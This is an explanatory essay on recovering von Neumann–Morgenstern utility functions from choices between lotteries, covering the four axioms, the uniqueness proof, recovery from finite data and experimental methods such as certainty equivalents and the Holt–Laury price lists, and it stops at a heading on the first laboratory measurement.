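# Recovering a utility function from choices between lotteries, and whether AI agents have complete preferences

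## What is a utility function, and what is the difference between ranking and measuring?

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome an agent might obtain, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use utility functions to describe choices, predict them, and check whether they are consistent. The agent is usually a person, though in decision theory the word covers anything capable of deliberation and action. An observer cannot see the numbers directly and has at best a record of the agent's choices. Recovering a utility function means inferring the numbers from that record.

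When an agent chooses among outcomes it is certain to get, its utility numbers show only how it ranks them. When it chooses among gambles with known probabilities, the numbers can also show how large the gap between two outcomes is compared with the gaps between other outcomes. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when such measurement is possible.

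### Preference, indifference and gaps

The notation x ≽ y means that the agent regards x as at least as good as y. If x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, the agent prefers x to y, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y, and regards the two options as equally good.

It is also possible that neither holds, in which case the agent has a preferential gap between x and y: it doesn't prefer either one, but it isn't exactly indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a plausible example, the choice between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view on which is better without thinking the two exactly equal. Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse because the agent might take either option in both cases.

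A lottery is a list of outcomes, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. The expression p·x + (1−p)·y means the lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise, where x and y may themselves be lotteries. In the theory, a lottery over lotteries is equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances, so a 50% chance of getting a ticket that wins half the time is equivalent to a 25% chance of winning.

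### The four axioms

The modern theory rests on four conditions on the relation ≽.

Completeness rules out gaps. For any x and y,

x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).

A café customer has complete preferences over the menu if, for any two items, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Whether this is a substantial demand depends on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, provided that the agent must choose something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On that view, a customer who neither prefers soup or salad nor is indifferent between them can still order one when she has to choose, so her order does not show that her preferences are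 complete.

Transitivity rules out circles:

if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

If the customer likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as juice, then she likes coffee at least as much as juice.

Independence concerns mixtures. For any x, y and z, and any probability p greater than zero,

x ≽ y exactly when p·x + (1−p)·z ≽ p·y + (1−p)·z.

Suppose somebody prefers an umbrella to a scarf, and a friend offers a choice of two coin tosses. Heads wins the umbrella in one and the scarf in the other, and tails wins the same coffee mug in both. Under independence, the mug makes no difference, and the person chooses the toss with the umbrella. The usual defence of independence is that a person gets only one of the prizes in a lottery. A left shoe is worth more to somebody who also has the right one, but nobody ends up with both the umbrella and the mug. Independence is still the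 most disputed of the four. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of lotteries where many people's choices violate it without seeming irrational.

The words "exactly when" matter in that definition because a one-way version, in which x ≽ y merely implies the same ranking of the mixtures, would allow preferences that no expected-utility maximiser has. Suppose a collector prefers being certain of owning a particular painting to everything else, and is indifferent among all lotteries that leave any risk of missing it, even between a 99% chance and a 1% chance. She satisfies the one-way version. The two-way version excludes her because she prefers the painting for certain to an even chance of it, but is indifferent once a coin toss halves the chance in each case.

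Continuity, finally, ensures that probabilities can always offset differences in value:

if x ≽ y ≽ z, then for some probability p, p·x + (1−p)·z ∼ y.

A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, accepting a very small chance of being killed by a car, even though few of them think they would accept any risk of death for ten dollars.

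### Ranking

In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller choosing a holiday ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 represent this ranking, and so do scores of 0, 1 and 10. Both sets of scores predict the same choice between any two of the cities, so an observer cannot distinguish between them from any number of choices between sure outcomes.

These are ordinal utilities, numbers that carry only the order of the options. When the set of options is finite, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. With such preferences, an observer can rank the options from worst to best, with ties allowed, and number them in that order. Any other numbers that keep the order work just as well, so sums, averages and differences of ordinal utilities mean nothing. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff score 0, 1 and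 10, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff looks nine times as large as the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. The traveller's choices fit scores of 0, 1 and 2 equally well, and with those scores the steps look equal.

Choices between certain outcomes can't distinguish the two sets of numbers, but a choice involving a lottery can. The traveller is offered either Bangkok for certain or a coin toss that gives Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. If she weighs lotteries by their average score, then with scores of 0, 1 and 2 the toss averages 1, the same as Bangkok, and she should be indifferent. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the toss averages 5, and she should take it.

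### Measuring

Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Multiplying the first set of numbers by 4 and adding 1 gives the second set.

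Numbers of this sort are cardinal utilities, and the standard comparison is with thermometers. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), so the ratio of the two differences is a fact about the temperatures. The ratio of the temperatures themselves depends on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, a companion to an encyclopedia entry on the philosopher, explains that this is because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. The same is true of the Christian and Buddhist calendars, which give different dates for two events but the same number of years between them. It therefore makes sense to claim that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three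 times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not that Cardiff has twice the utility of anything else.

Such a change of scale replaces u with a·u + b, where a is greater than zero. The number b moves the zero, and a changes the size of the unit. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation, and some authors call it a positive linear transformation.

The size of a step between two utilities also reflects how the agent feels about risk, because all of these numbers come from choices among gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between paying $60 and tossing a coin to pay either $100 or nothing. On a scale from 0 (paying $100) to 1 (paying nothing), paying $60 has a utility of 1/2. Perhaps saving the first $40 pleases this person exactly as much as saving the other $60, or perhaps the person just dislikes gambling. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such utilities measure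 strength of preference or are a new kind of quantity, and *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) leaves the question open.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far we have assumed that the traveller compares lotteries by their average score. The theorem replaces this assumption with the four axioms.

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. For a function u that gives each outcome a number, the expected utility of a lottery L is

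EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ),

where L yields outcome oₖ with probability pₖ. The agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a function u such that, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

This u is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function whose expected values match the agent's preferences differs from u only in its zero, its unit or both.

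The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the theorem. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should value a bet by the average utility of the prizes rather than the average amount of money, and suggested the logarithm as the utility of money. Bernoulli assumed the utility function, but by the early twentieth century many economists rejected such assumptions. Vilfredo Pareto had introduced ordinal utility in 1906, and consumer theory turned out to need nothing stronger. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this ordinalism to the positivist movement in science and philosophy.

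The way back to measurement came from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, in the 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey did not take probabilities as given. He began with a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. Suppose the agent prefers prize a to prize b, yet is indifferent between "a if heads, b if tails" and "b if heads, a if tails". Then the agent must think heads and tails equally likely. With such a coin Ramsey could compare differences. If the agent is indifferent between "a if heads, d if tails" and "b if heads, c if tails", then

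½u(a) + ½u(d) = ½u(b) + ½u(c),

and so u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d). The step from b to a is as large as the step from d to c.

Von Neumann rediscovered the idea. He and Morgenstern published a simpler version, with the probabilities stated in advance, in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The first edition discussed utility mostly in words, and the second edition, dated 1947, added the proof in an appendix.

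Independence is the one axiom of the four that does not appear in that appendix. Fishburn and Wakker explain that von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of lotteries rather than individual ones, with each class holding all the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Such mixing is well defined only if swapping a lottery for another from its class never changes the result, which is a form of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the operation to adding masses, where one object can stand in for another of equal mass, but this is an established empirical fact only for masses, not for preferences. The omission confused many economists. Norman Dalkey explained it in 1949, but his explanation went largely unnoticed, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. Independence first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in the same issue of the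 journal *Econometrica*.

### What it means to recover a utility function

The theorem derives numbers from preferences, so Cardiff gets the higher number because the traveller prefers it. The theorem doesn't imply that she consults a number, or that the number measures a quantity in her head. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* stresses that an agent who fits the theory need not see herself as maximising expected utility, or even have the concept. A recovered utility function is a compact summary of a pattern of choice. An observer can use a few numbers to work out what the agent would choose from any pair of lotteries over the same outcomes, including pairs that nobody has offered.

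The summary also leaves out some of what people feel about the options. Two travellers may agree about every lottery over the three cities, and so share a utility function, even though one longs to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the other two cities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, without further assumptions, such functions do not allow comparisons between people. We therefore can't tell from them which traveller would gain more from getting Cardiff.

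Whether anyone can recover a utility function is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

If an agent violates an axiom, no single utility function has expected values that match all of its preferences. An agent who would refuse any chance of death, however tiny, for ten dollars violates continuity. An agent with gaps in its preferences violates completeness, though a set of utility functions may still represent those preferences.

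Preferences between outcomes that are certain determine only the order of their utilities, but if preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms, they determine the whole utility function except for its zero and unit.

The uniqueness result assumes that the observer knows the agent's preference between every pair of lotteries. There are infinitely many pairs, but a real observer can ask only a finite number of questions. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to a lottery with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, but prefers the lottery once the chance of Cardiff is 80%. Then Bangkok's utility is between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. More questions can narrow this range, but they may never reduce it to a single number.

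*Preference Identification* (Lambert and colleagues, 2018) argues that more data does not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Infinitely many choices can settle that the agent prefers x to y, even when every finite set of choices leaves open that y is at least as good. So the observer needs some restriction on the possible preferences, and *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives a broad condition under which estimates from pairwise choices converge.

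Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering preferences. According to *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023), uniqueness is necessary for recovery but not sufficient, because a series of functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices and still converge to a function that does not describe the agent. This can happen even when the observer has the preferences exactly right. Suppose the observer reports the traveller's utilities as 0, 3/4 and 1, then keeps halving them. Every report is correct, because the unit is arbitrary, but the numbers approach 0, 0 and 0, which would make the traveller indifferent between all three cities. Fixing the zero and the unit solves the problem in this case. For a wide range of models, Chambers and colleagues prove that recovering the preferences is enough to recover the utility function when the outcomes are sums of money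 and the agent always prefers an option that pays more whatever happens. They extend the result to agents who make mistakes, provided that the agent remains more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, by a margin that does not shrink to zero.

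## What exactly do choices between lotteries pin down?

The proof that only the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary also gives utility a concrete meaning. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, then an outcome has utility p when the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

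### The proof

Take an agent that satisfies the four axioms, and a finite list of outcomes. Call the worst outcome w and the best b, and assume the agent prefers b to w. (Otherwise it is indifferent among all the outcomes, and any constant function describes its preferences.) Let G(p) be the best-or-worst gamble that gives b with probability p and w otherwise.

A higher chance of b always makes the gamble better. For example, G(0.7) and G(0.6) both give b in 60% of cases and w in another 30%. In the remaining 10%, G(0.7) gives b and G(0.6) gives w. Under independence the shared parts make no difference, so the agent prefers G(0.7).

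For any outcome x between the two extremes, continuity guarantees a probability p at which x ∼ G(p). There is only one such p. If x were also as good as some other gamble G(q), transitivity would make G(p) and G(q) equally good, but we have just seen that the one with the higher chance of b is better.

Suppose that u is a function whose expected values match the agent's preferences, and set u(w) = 0 and u(b) = 1. Since x and G(p) are equally good, they must have the same expected utility:

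u(x) = p·u(b) + (1−p)·u(w) = p·1 + (1−p)·0 = p.

Any other number leads to a wrong prediction about some choice. The traveller's utility for Bangkok is 0.75, so an observer who wrote down 0.8 would expect her to choose Bangkok over a 78% chance of Cardiff, when she would choose the gamble.

This argument assumed that a suitable u exists. To see that it does, define u(x) as the indifference probability p and check that averaging works. Take a lottery L that gives outcome oₖ with probability pₖ. The agent finds each oₖ exactly as good as the gamble G(u(oₖ)), so by independence we can swap in the gambles one at a time without making the lottery better or worse. After all the swaps the only prizes left are b and w, and the total chance of b is

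p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ),

which is the expected utility of L. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers the one with the higher total chance of b, and so the one with the higher expected utility.

If u fits a set of choices, so does any function v = a·u + b₀ with a greater than zero. The expected value of v for a lottery L is a·EU(L) + b₀, because the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two lotteries has the higher expected value.

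Conversely, let v be any function whose expected values match the agent's preferences. Since x is exactly as good as G(u(x)),

v(x) = u(x)·v(b) + (1 − u(x))·v(w) = [v(b) − v(w)]·u(x) + v(w).

This holds for every outcome x, so v is a positive affine transformation of u, with a = v(b) − v(w) and b₀ = v(w). The multiplier a is positive because the agent prefers b to w. Once someone has chosen utilities for two outcomes, the agent's preferences determine the rest.

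The two reference outcomes don't have to be the extremes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how to place an outcome that is better than both of them. Suppose the traveller likes Dublin more than Cardiff. The observer looks for the probability x at which the traveller is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a gamble that gives Dublin with probability x and Amsterdam otherwise. Then 1 = x·u(Dublin), so Dublin has a utility of 1/x, which is 2 if x is 0.5. An outcome worse than Amsterdam gets a negative utility. If the traveller is indifferent between Amsterdam for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of Cardiff and an 80% chance of staying at home, then 0 = 0.2·1 + 0.8·u(home), and staying at home has a utility of −0.25.

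The proof also shows that choices between lotteries can distinguish the two sets of scores, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 10, which choices between certain outcomes could not tell apart. No positive affine transformation turns one set into the other, because keeping 0 at 0 requires an added constant of zero, and keeping 1 at 1 then requires a multiplier of one, which leaves 2 at 2. The two sets must therefore disagree on some lotteries, such as the coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. On the scale from 0 to 1, Bangkok's utility is 1/2 with the first set and 1/10 with the second, so the sets disagree on how Bangkok compares with the gamble whenever the chance of Cardiff is between 10% and 50%. With a 30% chance, for example, the gamble averages 0.6 on the scores 0, 1, 2, which is worse than Bangkok's 1, but it averages 3 on the scores 0, 1, 10, which is better.

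### What the choices fix and what they leave open

A claim about utilities is meaningful only if it stays true when we replace u with a·u + b₀, for any positive a and any b₀. Claims about ratios of utility differences pass this test, because b₀ drops out of each difference and a cancels between the numerator and denominator. Ratios of temperature differences are likewise the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Claims that some outcome has a utility of 0 or 7 fail the test.

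Choices between lotteries also pin down the agent's attitude to risk. In *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, Bouyssou and Vansnick start from a choice between 500,000 francs for certain and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. The gamble is worth 750,000 francs on average, yet many people, including Bouyssou and Vansnick, would rather have the certain sum. If someone who maximises expected utility makes this choice, 500,000 francs must lie more than halfway up their utility scale from nothing to 1,500,000, although it is only a third of the way up in money. This remains true whatever zero and unit are used for the scale.

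For a smooth utility of money, economists often summarise a person's attitude to risk with the Arrow–Pratt measure, −u″/u′, where u′ is the slope of the curve and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Every function that fits the choices gives the same value, because a multiplies both u′ and u″ and so cancels, while adding b₀ doesn't change the slope. If u is √m, where m is the amount of money, the measure is 1/(2m), and it is the same for 10√m + 3. Somebody with either utility function would value the French gamble at only 375,000 francs, and would take the certain 500,000.

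Choices between lotteries don't tell us how one person's utilities compare with another's, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add them up. Suppose Ann and Ben must take a holiday together. Ann's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1, and Ben's are 1, 1/2 and 0. The totals are 1 for Amsterdam, 5/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, so Bangkok seems to be the best compromise. But utilities of 10, 5 and 0 fit Ben's choices equally well. With those numbers the totals are 10, 5.75 and 1, so Amsterdam has the highest total. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 avoids the problem only by assuming that the difference between best and worst outcomes matters equally to everyone, which choices between lotteries can't show.

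### Unique among functions used for averaging

The uniqueness result applies only to functions whose expected values rank the lotteries. An observer who just wants numbers that rank the lotteries correctly has many more candidates, because any increasing transformation of expected utility preserves the order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the exponential of expected utility does so, as does its square if no utility is negative.

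The order of squaring and averaging matters. For the traveller with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, an observer who works out the expected utility of each lottery and then squares it will predict all of her choices correctly. But an observer who squares the utilities of the cities first will average 0, 9/16 and 1. Because 0.6 is more than 9/16, this observer will expect her to give up Bangkok for a 60% chance of Cardiff, when she actually requires at least a 75% chance.

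Baccelli and Mongin therefore call such a function "relatively cardinal", because it is unique up to a positive affine transformation only given the expected-utility format. An "absolutely cardinal" function would have this uniqueness without assuming that format. They think much of the postwar argument among economists came from missing this distinction. Some participants thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem established an absolutely cardinal utility, but it does not. Others replied that the new utility was merely ordinal, and overlooked that choices between lotteries constrain u much more tightly than a ranking of cities does.

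A dispute in ethics depends partly on the same issue. The economist John Harsanyi claimed that two of his theorems about expected utility justify utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected, and John Weymark later formalized the objection. According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), their criticism rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusions need cardinal utility. The paper agrees with John Broome and Mathias Risse that Sen and Weymark had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but denies that this feature gives a compelling justification for treating the utilities as cardinal in ethics. An observer can average u or use some transformation of that average, and both are mathematically permissible, so a reason to favour the untransformed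 numbers has to come from outside the mathematics.

### Utility differences and strength of preference

A second misunderstanding concerns what the size of a utility difference means. Suppose an agent prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, where the letters now stand for any four outcomes. By the same rearrangement that Ramsey used,

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The agent's feelings about gambling may have affected its choice, so the choice alone doesn't show that the agent prefers w to x more strongly than it prefers y to z. Baccelli and Mongin report that many participants in the post-war debate inferred this stronger preference from such choices.

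In his 1954 article "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'", the economist Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two concepts of utility that had been confused. Earlier economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall used utility to analyse choices without risk, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility applies to choices with risk. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Ellsberg as the first to clarify the distinctive sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the concept.

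Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can differ from strength of preference. Suppose a traveller would be exactly as pleased to move up from Amsterdam to Bangkok as from Bangkok to Cardiff. On a scale of strength of preference, the cities are at 0, 1/2 and 1. But she dislikes uncertainty, and won't give up Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam unless the chance of Cardiff is at least 75%. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are then 0, 3/4 and 1. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as large in utility as the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, though the two steps are equal in strength of preference.

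Maurice Allais accepted the stronger reading and used it to argue against expected utility theory. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick, he argued at a Paris conference in 1952 that a theory of risk must account for both the psychological value of each prize and how widely that value is spread around its average. If u measures only psychological value, then a rule based only on the average of u leaves out the spread. In defense of expected utility, the statistician Leonard Savage denied that strength of preference without risk exists, or at least that anyone could measure it. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and later Peter Fishburn, replied that u describes preferences between lotteries, that a strength scale describes something else, and that the two need not be identical. On this view, u already includes the agent's attitude to spread.

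Bouyssou and Vansnick assume that the agent can compare strengths of preference between lotteries as well as between outcomes. They prove that the two scales then coincide, up to the choice of zero and unit, if and only if an even chance of any two lotteries lies midway between them in strength of preference. The condition is clearly necessary. To show that it is sufficient, they apply it repeatedly, which fixes the strength of a mixture in quarters, then eighths and so on, and any other probability lies between such fractions. The traveller who dislikes uncertainty violates the condition, because Bangkok is midway between the other two cities in strength but she ranks the coin toss between them below Bangkok. Bouyssou and Vansnick also reject a theorem that Allais published in 1985, which implied that the scales always coincide in this setting.

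None of the four axioms contains the midpoint condition, so an agent can satisfy all of them and still violate it. Testing the condition requires a measure of strength of preference that doesn't involve gambles. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested one in 1955. A person who owns a toaster and a waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender, and the choice shows which trade is the bigger improvement. Baccelli and Mongin see a difficulty when both trades are for the worse, because nobody would accept either voluntarily and an experimenter would have to force the choice. They still cautiously defend the idea that choices can reveal strength of preference.

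More recently, Greaves defended the stronger reading on different grounds in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi's critics object that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no established connection with well-being. This objection assumes that "well-being" already names a precise quantity, but Greaves argues that the term has no such precise and independent quantitative content. If that is right, utility cannot measure the wrong amount of well-being, because there is no definite amount for it to match. The defence is less help to someone who believes that people can directly compare how much they would gain from two changes. The traveller's comparisons of this kind conflict with her choices between gambles, and calling her utility "well-being" would not remove the conflict.

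### What a finite number of answers can show

The uniqueness proof relies on finding an exact point of indifference. A real observer asks questions with two possible answers and gradually narrows down where that point lies. Suppose another traveller's utility for Bangkok is 0.7, and the observer at first knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. The observer repeatedly offers a choice between Bangkok and a gamble on Cardiff or Amsterdam, each time setting the chance of Cardiff at the midpoint of the remaining range.

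| Chance of Cardiff | The traveller takes | Remaining range for Bangkok |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Bangkok | 0.5 to 1 |
| 75% | the gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 62.5% | Bangkok | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 68.75% | Bangkok | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 71.88% | the gamble | 0.6875 to 0.7188 |
| 70.31% | the gamble | 0.6875 to 0.7031 |
| 69.53% | Bangkok | 0.6953 to 0.7031 |

Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers it has a width of 1/128, or about 0.008. Three more answers would bring it below 0.001. With ten outcomes, eight of them lie between the extremes, and seven questions about each make 56 in all, once the observer knows which outcomes are best and worst. (This supposes an agent that never makes a mistake. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good.)

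If the observer takes the middle of each final range as the estimate, no estimate is off by more than 1/256. The error in the expected utility of a lottery is an average of these errors, so it can't exceed 1/256 either. The observer will therefore correctly predict the agent's choice between any two lotteries whose expected utilities differ by more than 1/128, however many outcomes they involve.

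Ratios of differences can be much less certain than the utilities themselves. For the traveller in the table, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is between 2.28 and 2.37 times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. If Bangkok's true utility were 0.99, seven answers would place it between 126/128 and 127/128, an equally narrow range, but the ratio could be anything from 63 to 127.

Halving the range works because the observer assumes from the start that the agent maximises expected utility, and chooses each question based on the last answer. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* covers questions fixed in advance and a much wider class of possible preferences. Its main theorem is that if the observer always picks a preference from the permitted class that fits all the answers so far, the estimates converge to a single preference, whichever fitting preference the observer picks at each stage.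 The theorem requires a technical condition on the set of options, which lotteries over a finite list of outcomes satisfy, and two substantial assumptions.

One requirement is that the observer's questions eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that the observer eventually asks about every pair of the options used in the questions.

The theorem also restricts the class of preferences the observer considers. When an agent picks x over y, the observer learns only that x is at least as good as y, so an agent that is indifferent between everything could produce any record of choices. The theorem therefore requires preferences to be "locally strict": whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y such that the agent strictly prefers the one near x. This excludes broad regions of indifference. The class must also be closed, meaning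 that if a sequence of permitted preferences converges, its limit is also permitted.

The need for a closed class is less obvious, and the article gives an example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the agent prefers larger numbers. Under a rival hypothesis, utility is 1 at 0, falls to 0 at 1/k, and then rises steadily back to 1. If no question involves 0, the observer can choose k large enough that every number in a finite list of questions is above 1/k, so the rival hypothesis fits every answer. As the list grows, these rival hypotheses approach a preference that treats 0 as at least as good as every other option, although it is actually the worst.

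Expected-utility preferences over a finite list of outcomes meet the requirement, provided that the observer rules out total indifference. The observer doesn't need to offer every kind of lottery. With three cities, lotteries that give each city a chance of between 30% and 40% would be enough, because an expected-utility maximiser trades one probability off against another at the same rate whatever the starting probabilities.

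Even when an observer recovers someone's preferences, a sequence of correct utility functions may converge to a useless one. Repeatedly halving the numbers was a simple case, but Chambers and colleagues show that the problem can remain even if the numbers are kept from shrinking to zero. Suppose the observer requires the squares of the three cities' utilities to add up to one. The utilities can still all approach 0.577, while the differences between them shrink by the same proportion at every stage. Each set of numbers describes the traveller correctly, but the limit makes her indifferent between the cities. For sums of money, the observer can avoid this by setting the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and that of the largest to 1.

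Their proof that this is enough uses the best-or-worst gamble. Suppose the estimated preferences converge to the true ones, but the estimated utility of some sum of money converges to 0.8 when its true utility is 0.7. According to the estimates, the agent finds the sum as good as a gamble with about an 80% chance of the largest prize. Since the estimated preferences converge to the true ones, the agent must in fact be indifferent between the sum and an 80% chance. But because the true utility is 0.7, the agent is also indifferent between the sum and a 70% chance, which is impossible if it prefers better odds of the largest prize.

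Chambers and colleagues show that a suitable series of questions exists for recovering an agent's preferences, assuming these are continuous and never rank a lottery below one that it dominates. (A lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money.) The observer must also see when the agent would accept either option, which a single pick doesn't show. Their earlier article uses only single picks, but assumes that the agent strictly prefers the dominating option.

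These results describe the long run and don't bound the error after a hundred questions. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* gives a bound for randomly drawn questions and an agent that sometimes errs, but the number of questions required rises steeply with each extra outcome.

All of these theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, while the theorem in the earlier article does not even require transitivity. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between two lotteries but has to pick one anyway, and its picks happen to match those of some expected-utility maximiser. The observer's estimates will converge to a complete preference that the agent does not have, and the observer will not be able to detect the mistake from the picks.

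## How is a utility function measured, and what distorts the result?

To measure an agent's utility function, an observer finds options between which the agent is indifferent, adjusting either the probabilities in a gamble or the sums of money. Both methods give the same utility curve if the agent maximises expected utility, but people's answers often give a different curve for each method.

### Finding a point of indifference

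The observer narrowed down the traveller's utility for Bangkok by holding the cities fixed and varying the probability. This is called the probability-equivalent method, and it works the same way for sums of money.

The certainty-equivalent method holds the gamble fixed and varies the certain sum. The usual version needs only coin tosses. With u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the steps are:

1. Find the sum c that is exactly as good as an even chance of $0 or $100. Its utility is 1/2.
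2. Find the sum that is exactly as good as an even chance of $0 or c. Its utility is 1/4.
3. Find the sum that is exactly as good as an even chance of c or $100. Its utility is 3/4.
4. Keep splitting the gaps in the same way until there are enough points to draw a curve.

Someone whose utility is the square root of money would answer $25, $6.25 and $56.25. The first answer becomes a prize in the later gambles, so a mistake in it affects the whole curve.

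A subject who merely states a certainty equivalent has no financial reason to answer carefully. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, gave subjects a reason by having them sell gambles. The subject owns a gamble and names the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the subject sells and receives the offer; otherwise the subject plays the gamble. Suppose the gamble is worth $40 to the subject. If they asked for $50, they would miss a random offer of $45, and if they asked for $30, they would have to sell at an offer of $35, so they can't do better than asking for $40.

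That argument considers each possible offer separately. Independence justifies this, but a subject who violates independence may prefer to name a different price. The procedure is also hard to follow, and *PRINCE* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2015) proposes an alternative partly because of this "opaqueness".

A price list replaces the single question with a column of simple choices. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people ten choices between a safe gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both gambles have a 10% chance of their higher prize in the first row, and that chance rises by ten percentage points per row to 100% in the last. Somebody who cares only about average winnings takes the safe gamble four times and then switches. Somebody with square-root utility takes it six times, because the safe gamble's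 expected utility is higher than the risky one's in the sixth row (1.35 against 1.30) but lower in the seventh (1.37 against 1.47).

To turn the switching point into a curve, the observer has to assume a family of curves. A common choice is m^(1−r)/(1−r), where m is the amount of money. The curve is a straight line when r is 0, has the shape of a square root when r is 0.5, and bends more sharply as r rises.

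| Safe choices | Range of r | Share of subjects, low stakes | Share of subjects, 20 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

When Holt and Laury paid real money, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 at low stakes to 6.0 with prizes 20 times as large and 7.2 with prizes 90 times as large. When the larger prizes were hypothetical, the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3. So people who only imagined the high stakes underestimated how cautious they would be. The increase also rules out a single value of r, because this family of curves predicts the same choices when every prize is multiplied by the same number.

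In the first low-stakes list, 28 of the 212 subjects switched from the safe gamble to the risky one and then back again, which may be a sign of carelessness or of incomplete preferences. Researchers have since also given price lists to language models.

### The first laboratory measurement

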